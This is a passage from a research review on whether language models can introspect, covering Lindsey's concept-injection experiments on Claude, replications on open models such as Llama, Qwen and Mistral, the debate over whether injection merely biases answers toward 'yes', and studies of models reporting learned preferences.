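The other model also had much less information than in Binder's experiment. It had seen the question and reached the same answer, but it had no record of how the target answers similar questions. Suppose the target relies heavily on a patient's age and the other model on chest pain. The target's explanation will probably mention age, which helps the predictor when the next patient is older, while the other model's explanation will mislead it. The experiment shows that explanations carry information about how a model decides, but not that an outsider who had studied the target's past answers would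 lack that information. Mayne and colleagues also excluded models from the target's family, so they could not check whether a closely related model's explanation would help as much. The Qwen models may have benefited from being able to draw on their written reasoning. The Gemma models wrote none, so their smaller gain is better evidence for introspection.

Blandfort and Pawar compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with an informed outsider's. They showed each model a record of its measured behaviour in some situations and asked it to predict the rest. The models' predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at +0.19, while those of Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, correlated at +0.28. An outsider with a good record can predict a model's habits better than the model can, though this may be because Sonnet is better at reading such records than some of the models tested.

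### Model size and learned preferences

Larger models do not consistently show better self-knowledge. Song and colleagues found no self-access even in their biggest models, and Blandfort and Pawar detected no clear improvement in self-reports from small models to frontier ones. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from Qwen 3 models became steadily more useful with size, but that result reflects the explanations' total value to a predictor, not their advantage over another model's explanations. Model size also can't explain why Li's and Karvonen's groups disagree, since both groups used the same two models.

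Model size mattered most in an experiment on learned preferences. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o models to make choices according to hidden weights, and the models could then report those weights. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

The model learns to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, has to choose between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. Each attribute has a random weight pᵢ between −100 and 100, and the value of a machine is

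U = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where xᵢ is the machine's value on attribute i, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of that attribute's range. With just two attributes, suppose price has a weight of −100 and capacity a weight of 40. A machine 20% of the way up the price range and 50% of the way up the capacity range scores −20 + 20 = 0. It beats a machine at 60% and 100%, which scores −60 + 40 = −20.

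The training examples contain only choices, not the weights. In a separate conversation, Atkinson and colleagues ask the model how heavily it weighted each attribute. Common sense is little help in answering because the weights are random. Gregor may well prefer noisy machines, for example. They also use the model's choices to infer the weights it actually applies, and they call the correlation between the inferred and reported weights "faithfulness".

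Models of every size learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the weights they used and the intended ones. Accurate reports were much rarer. In the first comparison of sizes, only the 32-billion-parameter model began to describe its new preferences correctly, and the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative faithfulness, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain. After they adjusted the training settings for the largest model, the result was much clearer:

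| Point in training | Match between choices and intended weights | Faithfulness of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | about 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model therefore learned to make the choices long before it could describe them, and it was never trained on the descriptions. But the researchers picked these settings from 15 random combinations partly because they produced faithful reports, so the 0.83 shows what a model of this size can do rather than what is typical. In a smaller check on Google's Gemma 4, the 31-billion-parameter model also gave faithful reports, but the much smaller E4B did not. Unlike the first model, Gemma showed no long delay between learning to choose and learning to report.

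Size isn't a hard limit either. Qwen3 14B failed to report its preferences when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the faithful checkpoint stored the preferences five or six layers earlier than the unfaithful one. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to use.

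This experiment can test grounding, which here means whether reports and choices depend on the same internal state. It doesn't test privileged access, because it has no second model that tries to report the same weights. An outsider with the list of choices could recover the weights by regression, as the researchers did.

Atkinson and colleagues trained small add-ons, each for one new character, on top of the faithful and unfaithful checkpoints. They estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to the model's choices and how much to its reports. Across 32 pairs of add-ons, the two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in faithful models and 0.08 in unfaithful ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and ran the model on the other. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share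 of the add-on's effect. These results are fairly good evidence that faithful reports and choices draw on the same stored preferences. But the two groups' similarity scores overlap, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is ungrounded.

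## Concept injection in Claude: the result to be reproduced

In the experiments on learned preferences, researchers had to infer a model's internal state from its choices. Concept injection avoids this step because the researcher puts the state into the model. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published the Claude results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* in October 2025, and a revised version followed in January 2026. Later studies on open models copy some parts of the protocol and change others.

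### The protocol

Lindsey makes a concept vector from a short prompt such as "Tell me about dust." At the last token before the reply, the model's activation should reflect what it is about to discuss. Subtracting an average over other words removes whatever all such prompts have in common:

v(w) = a(w) − (1/100) Σ a(b)

where a(w) is the activation for the word w, and b runs over 100 baseline words such as "desks", "laughter" and "justice". Each layer has its own version of v(w). The main experiment uses 50 words, mostly concrete nouns such as "trumpets", "volcanoes" and "denim", with a few abstract ones such as "peace" and "secrecy".

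At the start of the test conversation, an interpretability researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, the researcher announces the first trial and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

The injection starts at the line break just before the words "Trial 1" and continues to the end of the model's reply. At every token in that stretch, the researcher adds αv(w), the injection strength times the concept vector, to the activation at one chosen layer.

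Lindsey tried strengths α of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread roughly evenly through each model. Lindsey always injected the vector at the layer it came from, so a layer can do badly either because it represents the word poorly or because later layers can't use the change. Each combination of model, layer and strength got 50 trials, with words drawn at random from the list. The models answered at temperature 1, and only the first 100 tokens of each reply counted.

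For the first example in the paper, Lindsey used a different method, subtracting Claude Opus 4.1's activations on an ordinary prompt from its activations on a prompt in capital letters and injecting the difference. The model reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. The success rates come from the word list rather than from examples of this type, for which Lindsey picked the prompts and strengths by hand and generated the replies at temperature 0.

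### What counts as a success

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. Under the strict criterion, a trial succeeded only if the reply was coherent, claimed to notice an injected thought before naming the concept, and named the concept correctly. The judge accepted a closely related concept in place of the exact word. It rejected "Yes, I detect a volcano", which could mean that the model thought it sensed a real volcano.

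The judge's instructions are slightly more lenient than this summary suggests. A reply may claim detection and name the word at the same time, and the examples of acceptable replies include "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the word. A steered model might well write that sentence because the vector pushes it to mention the word, so it would be weak evidence of detection. A replication with a different judge or different instructions could get a different detection rate from identical replies.

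The strict criterion also covers only part of Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness, which requires accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. Naming the right concept shows accuracy. Claiming to detect a concept before naming it supports internality, because the model has not yet written anything that reveals the concept. A single reply cannot show grounding, which requires comparing injection trials with control trials. Lindsey concedes that the evidence for metacognitive representation is only indirect.

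### The 20% result

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 met the strict criterion on about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. Strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models (the versions Anthropic released to customers) never claimed to detect one.

With 50 trials per setting, 20% is ten successes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. The 20% is also the best result from a search over layers and strengths, and picking the best result tends to favour settings that scored well by chance. If the true rate were 15% at each of four settings, at least one would show 20% or more about 60% of the time. An open model that scored 12% in a replication would therefore not be clearly worse than Claude. The control result is more certain, although zero false positives in 100 trials is still compatible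 with a true rate of up to about 3%.

In an interview with VentureBeat, Lindsey described the experiments as "kind of on hard mode". Claude's training had not included such a task, and the model had to do all the introspection in a single pass through its layers.

Lindsey considers detecting an injected concept more interesting than naming it. Steered models tend to talk about the concept anyway, so a model that has said "yes" would probably go on to name it. The evidence for introspection is therefore mostly in the first few words of the reply, and several further tests on Opus 4.1 examine what produces them.

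| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept vector, best layer | Model detects and names the concept in about 20% of trials |
| No injection | No claims of detection in 100 trials |
| Random vector, as long as a concept vector at strength 8 | Claims of detection in 9 of 100 trials |
| Prompt that invites the model to discuss a concept either way | 18% detection in 50 trials |
| "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" | "Yes" answers rise from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggest introspection |

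The prompt in the fourth row tests whether the model says "yes" only so that it can talk about the injected concept. If a vector makes the model more likely to talk about volcanoes, claiming to detect a thought about volcanoes is the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could now deny any injection and still discuss volcanoes, but it claimed detection about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence against the explanation, though 50 trials are too few to reveal a small effect.

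Injection might also make the model say "yes" to anything. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater or whether the model gets tired. The rate of "yes" answers did not rise, although researchers working on open models dispute how much this control rules out.

The random vectors show that an unusual activation alone can sometimes trigger a report, but they have to be much larger than the concept vectors that work. Comparing 9% with 20% understates the difference, because the 20% counts only trials in which the model also named the concept. A random vector has no correct name, so the 9% counts every claim of detection.

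At strength 4, vectors pointing in the opposite direction to a concept were about as effective as ordinary concept vectors. With both random and reversed vectors, Opus 4.1 claimed to notice words with no apparent pattern, including "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness". Lindsey suspects the model made up these identifications, but thinks it may really have detected the injections. If so, detection and identification are partly separate abilities, and a replication should report a rate for each.

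When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it said "yes" much more often with an injection than without one, but almost never described the concept. Explaining the setup in advance seems to help, so the 20% figure does not measure how often Claude would notice an injected concept unprompted.

Lindsey compared famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs, with 50 vectors for each. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", and had at least some successes in every category. A replication may therefore get a different success rate just because it uses a different word list.

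### How detection fails

At low strengths, the usual failure is a plain denial of any injected thought. The signal may be too weak, but this can't explain every case, since some concepts go undetected at strengths that are sufficient for others.

Sometimes the model denies an injection even though the injected concept shows up in its reply. With the "ocean" vector injected, the model once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey counts this as a failure of introspection, or at least a failure to demonstrate it, since the model could have detected the injection but denied it out of trained habit.

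At high strengths, the injected concept dominates the model's output. With the vector for "dust", the model describes a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and with the vector for "vegetables", it says that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At still higher strengths, the output is often garbled. The usable range of strengths is narrow, and where it falls varies by concept.

When a concept is injected in a late layer, the model sometimes recognizes it only after it has appeared in the output. In one trial with "amphitheaters", Opus 4.1 first denied any injection, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and then correctly reported the thought. The model could have inferred the concept from its own sentence, so the strict criterion excludes this trial. A looser rule that accepts any correct report would count it as a success.

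### Which Claude models could do it

Lindsey tested nine production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and 4.1 performed clearly best, but among the other seven, the more capable models did not consistently do better. Anthropic's paper suggests that introspection may improve as models do, but Lindsey was more cautious in a Transformer news article, *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, saying "there's not a clear trend line".

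The study also included "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic does not release. They start from the same pretrained models as the production versions but are post-trained to minimise refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some older production models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their helpful-only variants did better. The variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 made clearly more correct detections than false positives. Apparently, these models had the ability and ordinary post-training made it harder to see.

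Other helpful-only variants often claimed to detect thoughts when none had been injected. On such trials, Opus 4's variant most often named "apple" or "elephant". A model that has learned to deny having unusual mental states will rarely give false positives, but it will also miss injections that a more forthcoming model would report. The 20% detection rate and the production models' 0% false-positive rate may therefore both depend on how readily Claude says "yes", as well as on how well it detects injections.

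Base models, which have had no post-training, did worst. They had fairly high false positive rates, and none scored above zero on Lindsey's net measure, which subtracts the false positive rate from the rate of correct detection and identification. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to strong introspective awareness.

However, the measure penalizes a model that often claims detection. Suppose a base model claims to detect a thought in 30% of control trials and 50% of injection trials, and names the right concept in half of the injection trials where it claims detection. Injection makes it more likely to claim detection, but its net score is 25 − 30 = −5 points. The base models clearly failed the test as a whole, but their net scores don't show that they had no information about the injections.

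Lindsey can't tell from the comparison across production models what gave Opus 4 and 4.1 their lead, because Claude models differ in size, pretraining data and post-training all at once. A better way to study the effect of post-training is to compare open models at several stages of it, since the pretrained model stays the same.

Lindsey tentatively suggests that the model may detect injections through a mechanism that responds when activations differ from those expected in the context. Such a mechanism would have to account for the prompt, because a strong representation of "volcano" is normal in a conversation about volcanoes. It must also have developed for some other purpose, because the models never encountered injections in training.

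### The three companion experiments

The first companion experiment tested whether models confuse an injected concept with something they have read. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, such as one about an old clock ticking on a wall, and injected an unrelated concept only at that sentence's tokens. In one version the model had to name the word it thought about while reading, and in another it had to repeat the sentence. A judge model matched the named word to the closest of ten listed words, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The repeated sentence had to match the original exactly.

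All nine models performed both tasks well above chance on the same sentence and concept, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The most effective layer in Opus 4.1 was the same as in the main experiment. The result was sensitive to wording, and removing the instruction "Answer immediately" made the Opus models perform much worse. This result is also less surprising than the detection result, because earlier research had shown that middle and late layers contain abstract representations distinct from the input text, and the model only has to use the right ones for each question. Since the model is asked outright for a word, it does not need to detect anything unusual.

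The second experiment used prefilling, in which a user writes part of the model's reply for it. Lindsey again asked for the word that came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it meant to say the word, the model normally replied that it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread at the tokens of the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it.

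Injecting a different word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the forced answer. The timing suggests that the model checks the forced word against activations from before the reply, which Lindsey describes as its earlier intention. However, the injection could instead make the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" would look like a reasonable answer whatever the model had planned to say. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, but a model can read a text correctly and still associate it with bread. Injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle, and the layer that worked best in the main experiment had no effect here. Lindsey takes this as a sign that Claude has several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to inspect itself.

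The third experiment involves no injection. Lindsey tells the model to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measures how closely the model's activations align with the concept vector for aquariums. In every model, the concept was stronger after "think about" than after "don't think about", and in most it remained above the baseline even after "don't think about". Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction.

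The older and less capable models typically showed the larger gap between the two instructions, so this experiment does not follow the pattern of the others. The more recent models also differed at the last layer, where the concept had faded to the baseline in Opus 4.1 but was still present in the Claude 3 models, as if they were about to output the word. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspective awareness, because a model could simply carry a word forward from the prompt more strongly when the prompt marks it as important.

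### Newer Claude models

Anthropic's later research papers do not seem to include a rerun of the original detection test on newer Claude models. The closest published work is a variant in Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in a layer's activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought and asked what it detected. But they also wrote the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name it. Without an injection, the most likely word was "elephant", which was also one of the most common false reports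 from the helpful-only Opus 4. When they injected a lens direction at the tokens of the user's message, the model named the injected concept in most trials.

This rate is not comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because the researchers supplied the claim of detection themselves. But it is stronger evidence about naming, because the injection covers only the user's message, so the model is not being steered while it writes the reply. When the injected concept was "lightning", the word became likely only when the model had to name its thought in the reply.

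Gurnee and colleagues also split concept vectors made with Lindsey's recipe into a combination of up to 16 lens directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of a vector's variance, but at its best strength it led the model to name the concept nearly as often as pure lens directions did. The remainder rarely did so, even at strengths several times greater. Most of a standard concept vector therefore seems to contribute little to naming the concept. The test can't show whether it helps the model notice the injection, because the claim of detection was supplied in advance.

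The paper also tests whether models can control their activations on request. While copying an unrelated text, the newer models represented a concept much more often when told to think about it than when told to ignore it. Even when told to ignore it, they represented it more than when given no instruction. In some cases, mentioning a concept strengthened its representation almost as much as telling the model to focus on it. A strong representation after an instruction to think about a concept is therefore not, by itself, good evidence of deliberate control.

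Derek Shiller reviewed a year of concept injection research in *LLM Introspection* (2026). He thinks other explanations account for much of what looks like introspection in open models, and that researchers with access to closed models now have to show that their models are different.

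## Does injection only push answers toward yes? Tests on Llama 8B, Mistral 22B and fourteen other models

Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, gave Lindsey's prompt to Llama 3.1 8B. At the best injection layer and strength, the model claimed to detect a thought and named it correctly 20% of the time, the same rate as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Across all the settings the researchers tried, the rate was 3.3%. The 20% may represent only two concepts out of ten, because the paper's appendix lists ten concepts and they sampled at temperature 0. Still, either a model this small shares an ability that Lindsey found mainly in the most capable Claude models, or a model can pass the test without that ability.

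A model can pass the test without detecting the injection. Injection disturbs the model and makes its usual answer, "no", less likely, so it sometimes says "yes" instead. The active concept vector then leads it to name the right concept, as Lindsey also expected, and the reply meets the strict criterion. The dispute is about whether the "yes" comes from this disturbance or from detecting the injection.

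Critics suggest that injection might push every answer toward "yes", or that it might weaken any confident answer, moving "no" toward "yes" and "yes" toward "no". Most researchers use control questions whose correct answer is "no", which can't distinguish the two effects because both would move the answer toward "yes".

### Why counting answers can miss the effect

Both versions are easiest to see in the logit gap, which is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If the model can only choose between those two words, a gap of d gives

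P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose an injection adds 5 to the gap on every question:

| Question | Gap before | Gap after | Chance of "yes" before | Chance of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | −5 | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −3 | +2 | 5% | 88% |

The injection moved both gaps by the same amount, but anyone counting answers would conclude that it affected only the question about thoughts, because they would expect fewer than one "yes" in 100 answers about the Earth.

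*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* names a bias toward "yes" and a loss of confidence as explanations to rule out. Lindsey's control with unrelated questions could have missed either because it only counted answers.

A rough calculation shows how large a push toward "yes" could have gone unnoticed. Claude's true false-positive rate could be as high as 3%, which is a yes–no logit gap of about −3.5. Raising that rate to 20%, a gap of about −1.4, would take a push of about 2 logits. The same push would move a factual question from −10 to −8, and the model would still say "yes" only about once in 3,000 answers. If Claude's true false-positive rate was only 0.1%, the push would have to be about 5.5 logits, and the factual question would still get a "yes" only about 1% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative because Claude answers in sentences. Half of the control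 questions were about the model itself and may start closer to zero, which would make them more sensitive to a push, but Lindsey does not report their logits.

One Claude result counts against the idea that only the size of a disturbance matters. Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to work.

### Measuring the gap in Mistral 22B and Llama 3.1 8B

Godet (2025) measured the gap directly in *Introspection or confusion?*, mainly using Mistral 22B. The prompt told the model it was being tested on its sensitivity to its own activations, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. The injected vector was the difference between "HI! HOW ARE YOU?" and "Hi! How are you?", similar to Lindsey's all-caps example. As a control, Godet asked the model whether it believed that 1+1=3.

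As the injection got stronger, the gap rose in the same way on both questions. The two gaps also rose and fell together from layer to layer. The curves show that the gap on the question about thoughts crossed zero first, which is why, at a strength of about 6, the model answered "yes" to that question and "no" to the one about arithmetic, as an introspective model would. Random vectors had a similar effect, and Godet saw the same pattern in Qwen and Llama models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

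Godet's explanation is that the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits averages around zero, so almost any disturbance will pull a very negative gap back up. However, the test is narrow, because the main plots use one vector and one control question, and Godet injected at the last token of the prompt. The model computes its answer from that token, so a disturbance there affects the logits directly.

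A commenter on Godet's post reran the test on Gemma 2 9B and 27B, using concept vectors closer to Lindsey's, and got mixed results. The two gaps rose together for "water" but separated for "sandwich". For "logic" in the 27B model, the answer about thoughts flipped to "yes" while the control gap stayed below its starting value. Neither a general push toward "yes" nor a loss of confidence would explain that result. The commenter saw more of this separation in the 27B model, but didn't report how often each pattern occurred.

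Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, compared how injection shifted Llama 3.1 8B's answers to a question about injected thoughts and to factual questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, the two sets of shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.006 ± 0.033 logits. The whole apparent detection signal in this test was therefore a general shift toward "yes".

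Equal shifts across questions suggest that injection pushes answers toward "yes" rather than making the model less confident. If injection weakened answers in proportion to their firmness, the shifts would be equal only if all the questions started with about the same gap between "yes" and "no".

The experiment doesn't fully explain the 20% result in the same model. That result came from an injection strength of 9, while the yes-or-no test used a different prompt and went only up to 5. The same explanation is still plausible, because a stronger injection would presumably disturb the model more.

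Hahami and colleagues suggest that injection may not cause a general push toward "yes" in larger models. They treat Lindsey's control as evidence that it didn't in Claude, but a control that counts answers can't establish this. For small models, they instead asked which sentence received the injection or which received the stronger one, because such a push doesn't help a model answer either question.

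### The same comparison in fourteen models

Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, extended the comparison to 14 models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Sridharan injected 50 concepts into each model at seven depths and five strengths, which makes 1,750 combinations. The prompt repeated Lindsey's explanation of the setup and then demanded "YES" or "NO". The result is an introspection score:

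score = (D₁ − D₀) − (F₁ − F₀)

D is the logit gap on the detection question, and F is the gap on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?". Subscript 1 means with injection and 0 means without. If injection moves the detection gap from −6 to −2 and the factual gap from −9 to −6, the score is 4 − 3 = +1. An introspective model should have a clearly positive score, because an injected thought is relevant to the detection question but not to the factual ones.

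The overall mean was +0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163. But some models were nowhere near zero:

| Model | Introspection score |
|---|---|
| Qwen-1.7B | +4.14 |
| Llama-3B | +3.27 |
| OLMo-7B | −2.79 |
| Qwen-32B | −2.83 |

Sridharan calls the result "mixed, but largely deflationary". The average only weakly supports the deflationary part. If only Qwen-1.7B could detect injections, negative scores from other models might still bring the average to zero. The confidence interval also looks too narrow for a conclusion about open models in general. With only 14 models, the four scores in the table already imply an interval of at least one logit on either side of the mean. The published interval is about 0.15 on either side, which makes sense if each concept in each model was treated as separate evidence, but the results for 50 concepts tested in one model are all affected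 by that model's quirks.

A score far from zero is also hard to interpret, because the two questions may start from different gaps. *The Logit Experiment*, Sridharan's page of detailed results for three Qwen models, gives the starting points:

| Model | Detection gap before injection | Factual gap before injection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | −15.5 | −17.8 | −0.52 |
| Qwen-14B | −25.1 | −25.5 | −0.35 |
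| Qwen-32B | −2.4 | −8.9 | −2.83 |

In all three, the factual questions started further below zero and then moved further up. In the 32B model, the detection gap rose by 0.72 logits and the factual gap by 3.55. Sridharan describes this model's detection response as "essentially locked", but the detection gap had less room to shrink, because it started at −2.4 and the factual gap at −8.9. Relative to their starting sizes, the two gaps shrank by fairly similar amounts, 30% and 40%. The strongly negative score may therefore be weak evidence either for or against introspection.

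Qwen-32B is also a real example of how counting answers can mislead. Its average logit gaps correspond to a rise in the probability of "yes" from about 8% to 16% on the detection question and from about 0.01% to 0.5% on the factual ones. Someone counting answers would see a modest sign of detection and almost no yes-bias, even though the logit gap moved five times as far on the factual questions.

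The same problem could produce a high score if the detection question starts from a firmer "no" than the factual questions. Across the 14 models, questions with the most negative gaps tended to move furthest toward "yes". This may or may not explain the results for Qwen-1.7B and Llama-3B. A better control would use factual questions with the same starting gap as the detection question.

The detailed results give some further evidence against detection in the Qwen models. Differences in the factual shift account for 80% of the variance in the detection shift in the 8B model and 88% in the 14B model. Stronger injections also made the score worse in all three models. In the 8B model, it fell from −0.29 at the lowest strength to −0.84 at the highest. The results don't show whether injections weaker than those Sridharan tried would score better.

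Results for single concepts also differ from Claude's. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns, whereas Qwen-8B did best on concrete ones such as "satellites". In Qwen-8B, the vector for "secrecy" raised the detection gap by 6.3 logits, but it raised the factual gap by 9.2.

### Asking about the wrong concept

Even if a general disturbance explains much of the shift toward "yes", the model might still recognise what was injected. To test this, Sridharan told each model that there might be an injected thought about a particular word, such as "oceans", and asked whether it detected one. The injected vector was for oceans in some trials and for a very different concept, such as masquerades, in others.

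A model that can identify the injected concept should answer "yes" more readily when the question names that concept. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference, and most estimates were close to zero. This is better evidence than the average introspection score because the result holds for each model and both conditions use the same question with the same starting gap.

But this is evidence about identification more than detection, because a model that detects a disturbance without identifying its content would also fail the test. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that large open models can detect an anomaly through direct access to their internal states but can't reliably identify the concept. The wording may also matter. If a model detects whatever does not fit the context, as Lindsey suspects, an injection of "oceans" might be harder to detect after a question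 about oceans.

Sridharan concludes that the models fail two of Lindsey's conditions for introspective awareness, internality and metacognitive representation. The conclusion about internality doesn't seem to follow. The test measures the first word of the answer, so the injection cannot have influenced that word through anything the model had already written. The conclusion about metacognitive representation is stronger, but a model can meet Lindsey's definition by registering only some property of a thought, such as that it was unusual, and the test does not rule that out.

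### Reversing the questions

Sridharan's third test distinguishes a push toward "yes" from a loss of confidence. The factual questions are now ones whose correct answer is "yes", such as "Is the Earth round?". A general push toward "yes" would make that answer more likely, while a loss of confidence would shift it toward "no". The detection question becomes "Was this a control trial (no injection)?". After an injection, an introspective model should shift toward "no" on this question, and by a larger amount than on the factual questions.

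Every combination occurred in at least one model:

| Model | Shift on "Was this a control trial?" | Shift on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-235B | Toward "no" | Toward "no" |
| Mistral-123B | Toward "no" | Toward "yes" |
| Qwen-14B | Toward "yes" | Toward "no" |
| Gemma-1B | Toward "yes" | Toward "yes" |

Qwen-235B would have looked introspective without the factual questions. Mistral-123B behaved as Sridharan had said an introspective model should, while Qwen-14B did the reverse and became more likely to say that nothing had been injected. Sridharan suspects that the wording of the reversed question confused some models. That is plausible, but it means the detection half of this test is largely inconclusive.

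The factual half of the questions is more informative. Injection made Qwen-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-235B less sure of obvious truths, which a plain push toward "yes" can't do. The pattern became clearer when Sridharan sorted all the questions by their starting gap, because large gaps tended to shrink whether they were positive or negative. Loss of confidence therefore fits these models better than a yes-bias does, although it doesn't fit the averages for Gemma-1B or Mistral-123B, or the equal shifts in Llama 3.1 8B.

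Sridharan offers two possible explanations for why the gaps shrink, but tested neither. Injection may move the residual stream into a range that is unusual for later layers, which makes their output less decisive. Or it may raise the logits of words related to the concept and disturb the other words indirectly. Sridharan adds that the results don't show that open models are incapable of introspection.

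A later experiment, Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), also found lower confidence after an intervention. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed, then compared their answers with those from sham runs, where nothing had been altered. The answers would pick out the altered run from a pair of one altered and one sham run 50.07% of the time, no better than guessing. Detection or a strong push toward "yes" would have raised this figure, so the interventions caused neither detection nor a noticeable yes-bias.

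Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer in every trial that Ferrara could score. But it was less confident in that answer after a real intervention, and using its confidence to identify the altered run would be right 64.7% of the time. The model could be weakly detecting the intervention without changing its answer, or this could just be the loss of confidence that Sridharan describes.

### The dispute over timing and logits

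When Sridharan posted the results, a commenter pointed out that they seemed to conflict with vgel's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*. That earlier study of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had found a large effect on the question about injected thoughts and almost none on unrelated questions. Sridharan replied that the new study covered far more models and concepts, and that it measured logits while vgel's controls used probabilities, which barely change when "yes" starts out very unlikely.

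vgel then read Sridharan's code and objected that the injection stayed on while the model answered, whereas vgel's own experiment stops it before the question. vgel argues that active steering adds a lot of noise unrelated to the concept, and that it makes any correct naming worthless as evidence, since the vector is promoting the word at that very moment.

The point about naming is right, and Sridharan's explanation of how models name the concept depends on the same fact. But Lindsey also left the injection on until the end of the model's reply, so Sridharan's experiment is closer to the original in this respect than vgel's is. The counterargument defends vgel's result but does not refute the objection to the Claude protocol.

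Sridharan's point about probabilities is also correct in principle, and vgel's published figures make it possible to check how much it matters. These figures come from a prompt that included a text arguing that language models can introspect:

| Injected concept | Question | Chance of "yes" | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Injected thought | 0.757% → 53.1% | 5.0 |
| Cat | Unrelated questions | 0.001% → 0.005% | about 1.6 |
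| Bread | Injected thought | 0.757% → 20.2% | 3.5 |
| Bread | Unrelated questions | 0.001% → 0.003% | about 1.1 |

The control shifts are approximate because vgel gives those probabilities to only one significant digit. The effect of "cat" on the question about thoughts is about 13,000 times its effect on the controls when measured in probabilities, but only about three times when measured in logits. So injection also shifted answers to unrelated questions toward "yes", which was hard to see in the percentages, but this shift is too small to account for the main effect.

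A general loss of confidence doesn't explain the difference either. It should move both gaps toward zero, and the control gap, which started at about −11.5, had the most room to shrink. But the control gap moved less than the gap on the question about thoughts, which went from −4.9 to slightly above zero. Loss of confidence alone shouldn't make "yes" the more likely answer.

The choice of control questions is a bigger weakness. vgel dropped every question to which the undisturbed model had more than a 1% chance of answering "yes", but a push toward "yes" would be easiest to see in the probabilities for those questions. *Latent Introspection*, the later paper by vgel's group, includes a few questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injection shifted the chance of "yes" on these by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with up to 39.1 points on the question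 about thoughts, and in several conditions the shift was larger on the confusing questions. Questions that a model is unsure about can apparently be sensitive to an injection even after the injection has stopped.

In a similar earlier argument with vgel, Godet objected that strong steering makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything and that the controls were not systematic enough. After vgel answered, Godet accepted that "something like introspection was going on", but still held that it is hard to separate from noise in this kind of experiment. Godet then asked models where the injection was, expecting the test to fail in such small models, and became more convinced when it worked.

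## Hidden detection in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B

The experiment that vgel (Theia Pearson-Vogel) defended in these disputes comes from a December 2025 blog post. Pearson-Vogel injected the concept of a cat into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open Alibaba model for programming, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model said no, but the injection had raised the probability of "yes" from 0.15% to 0.52%.

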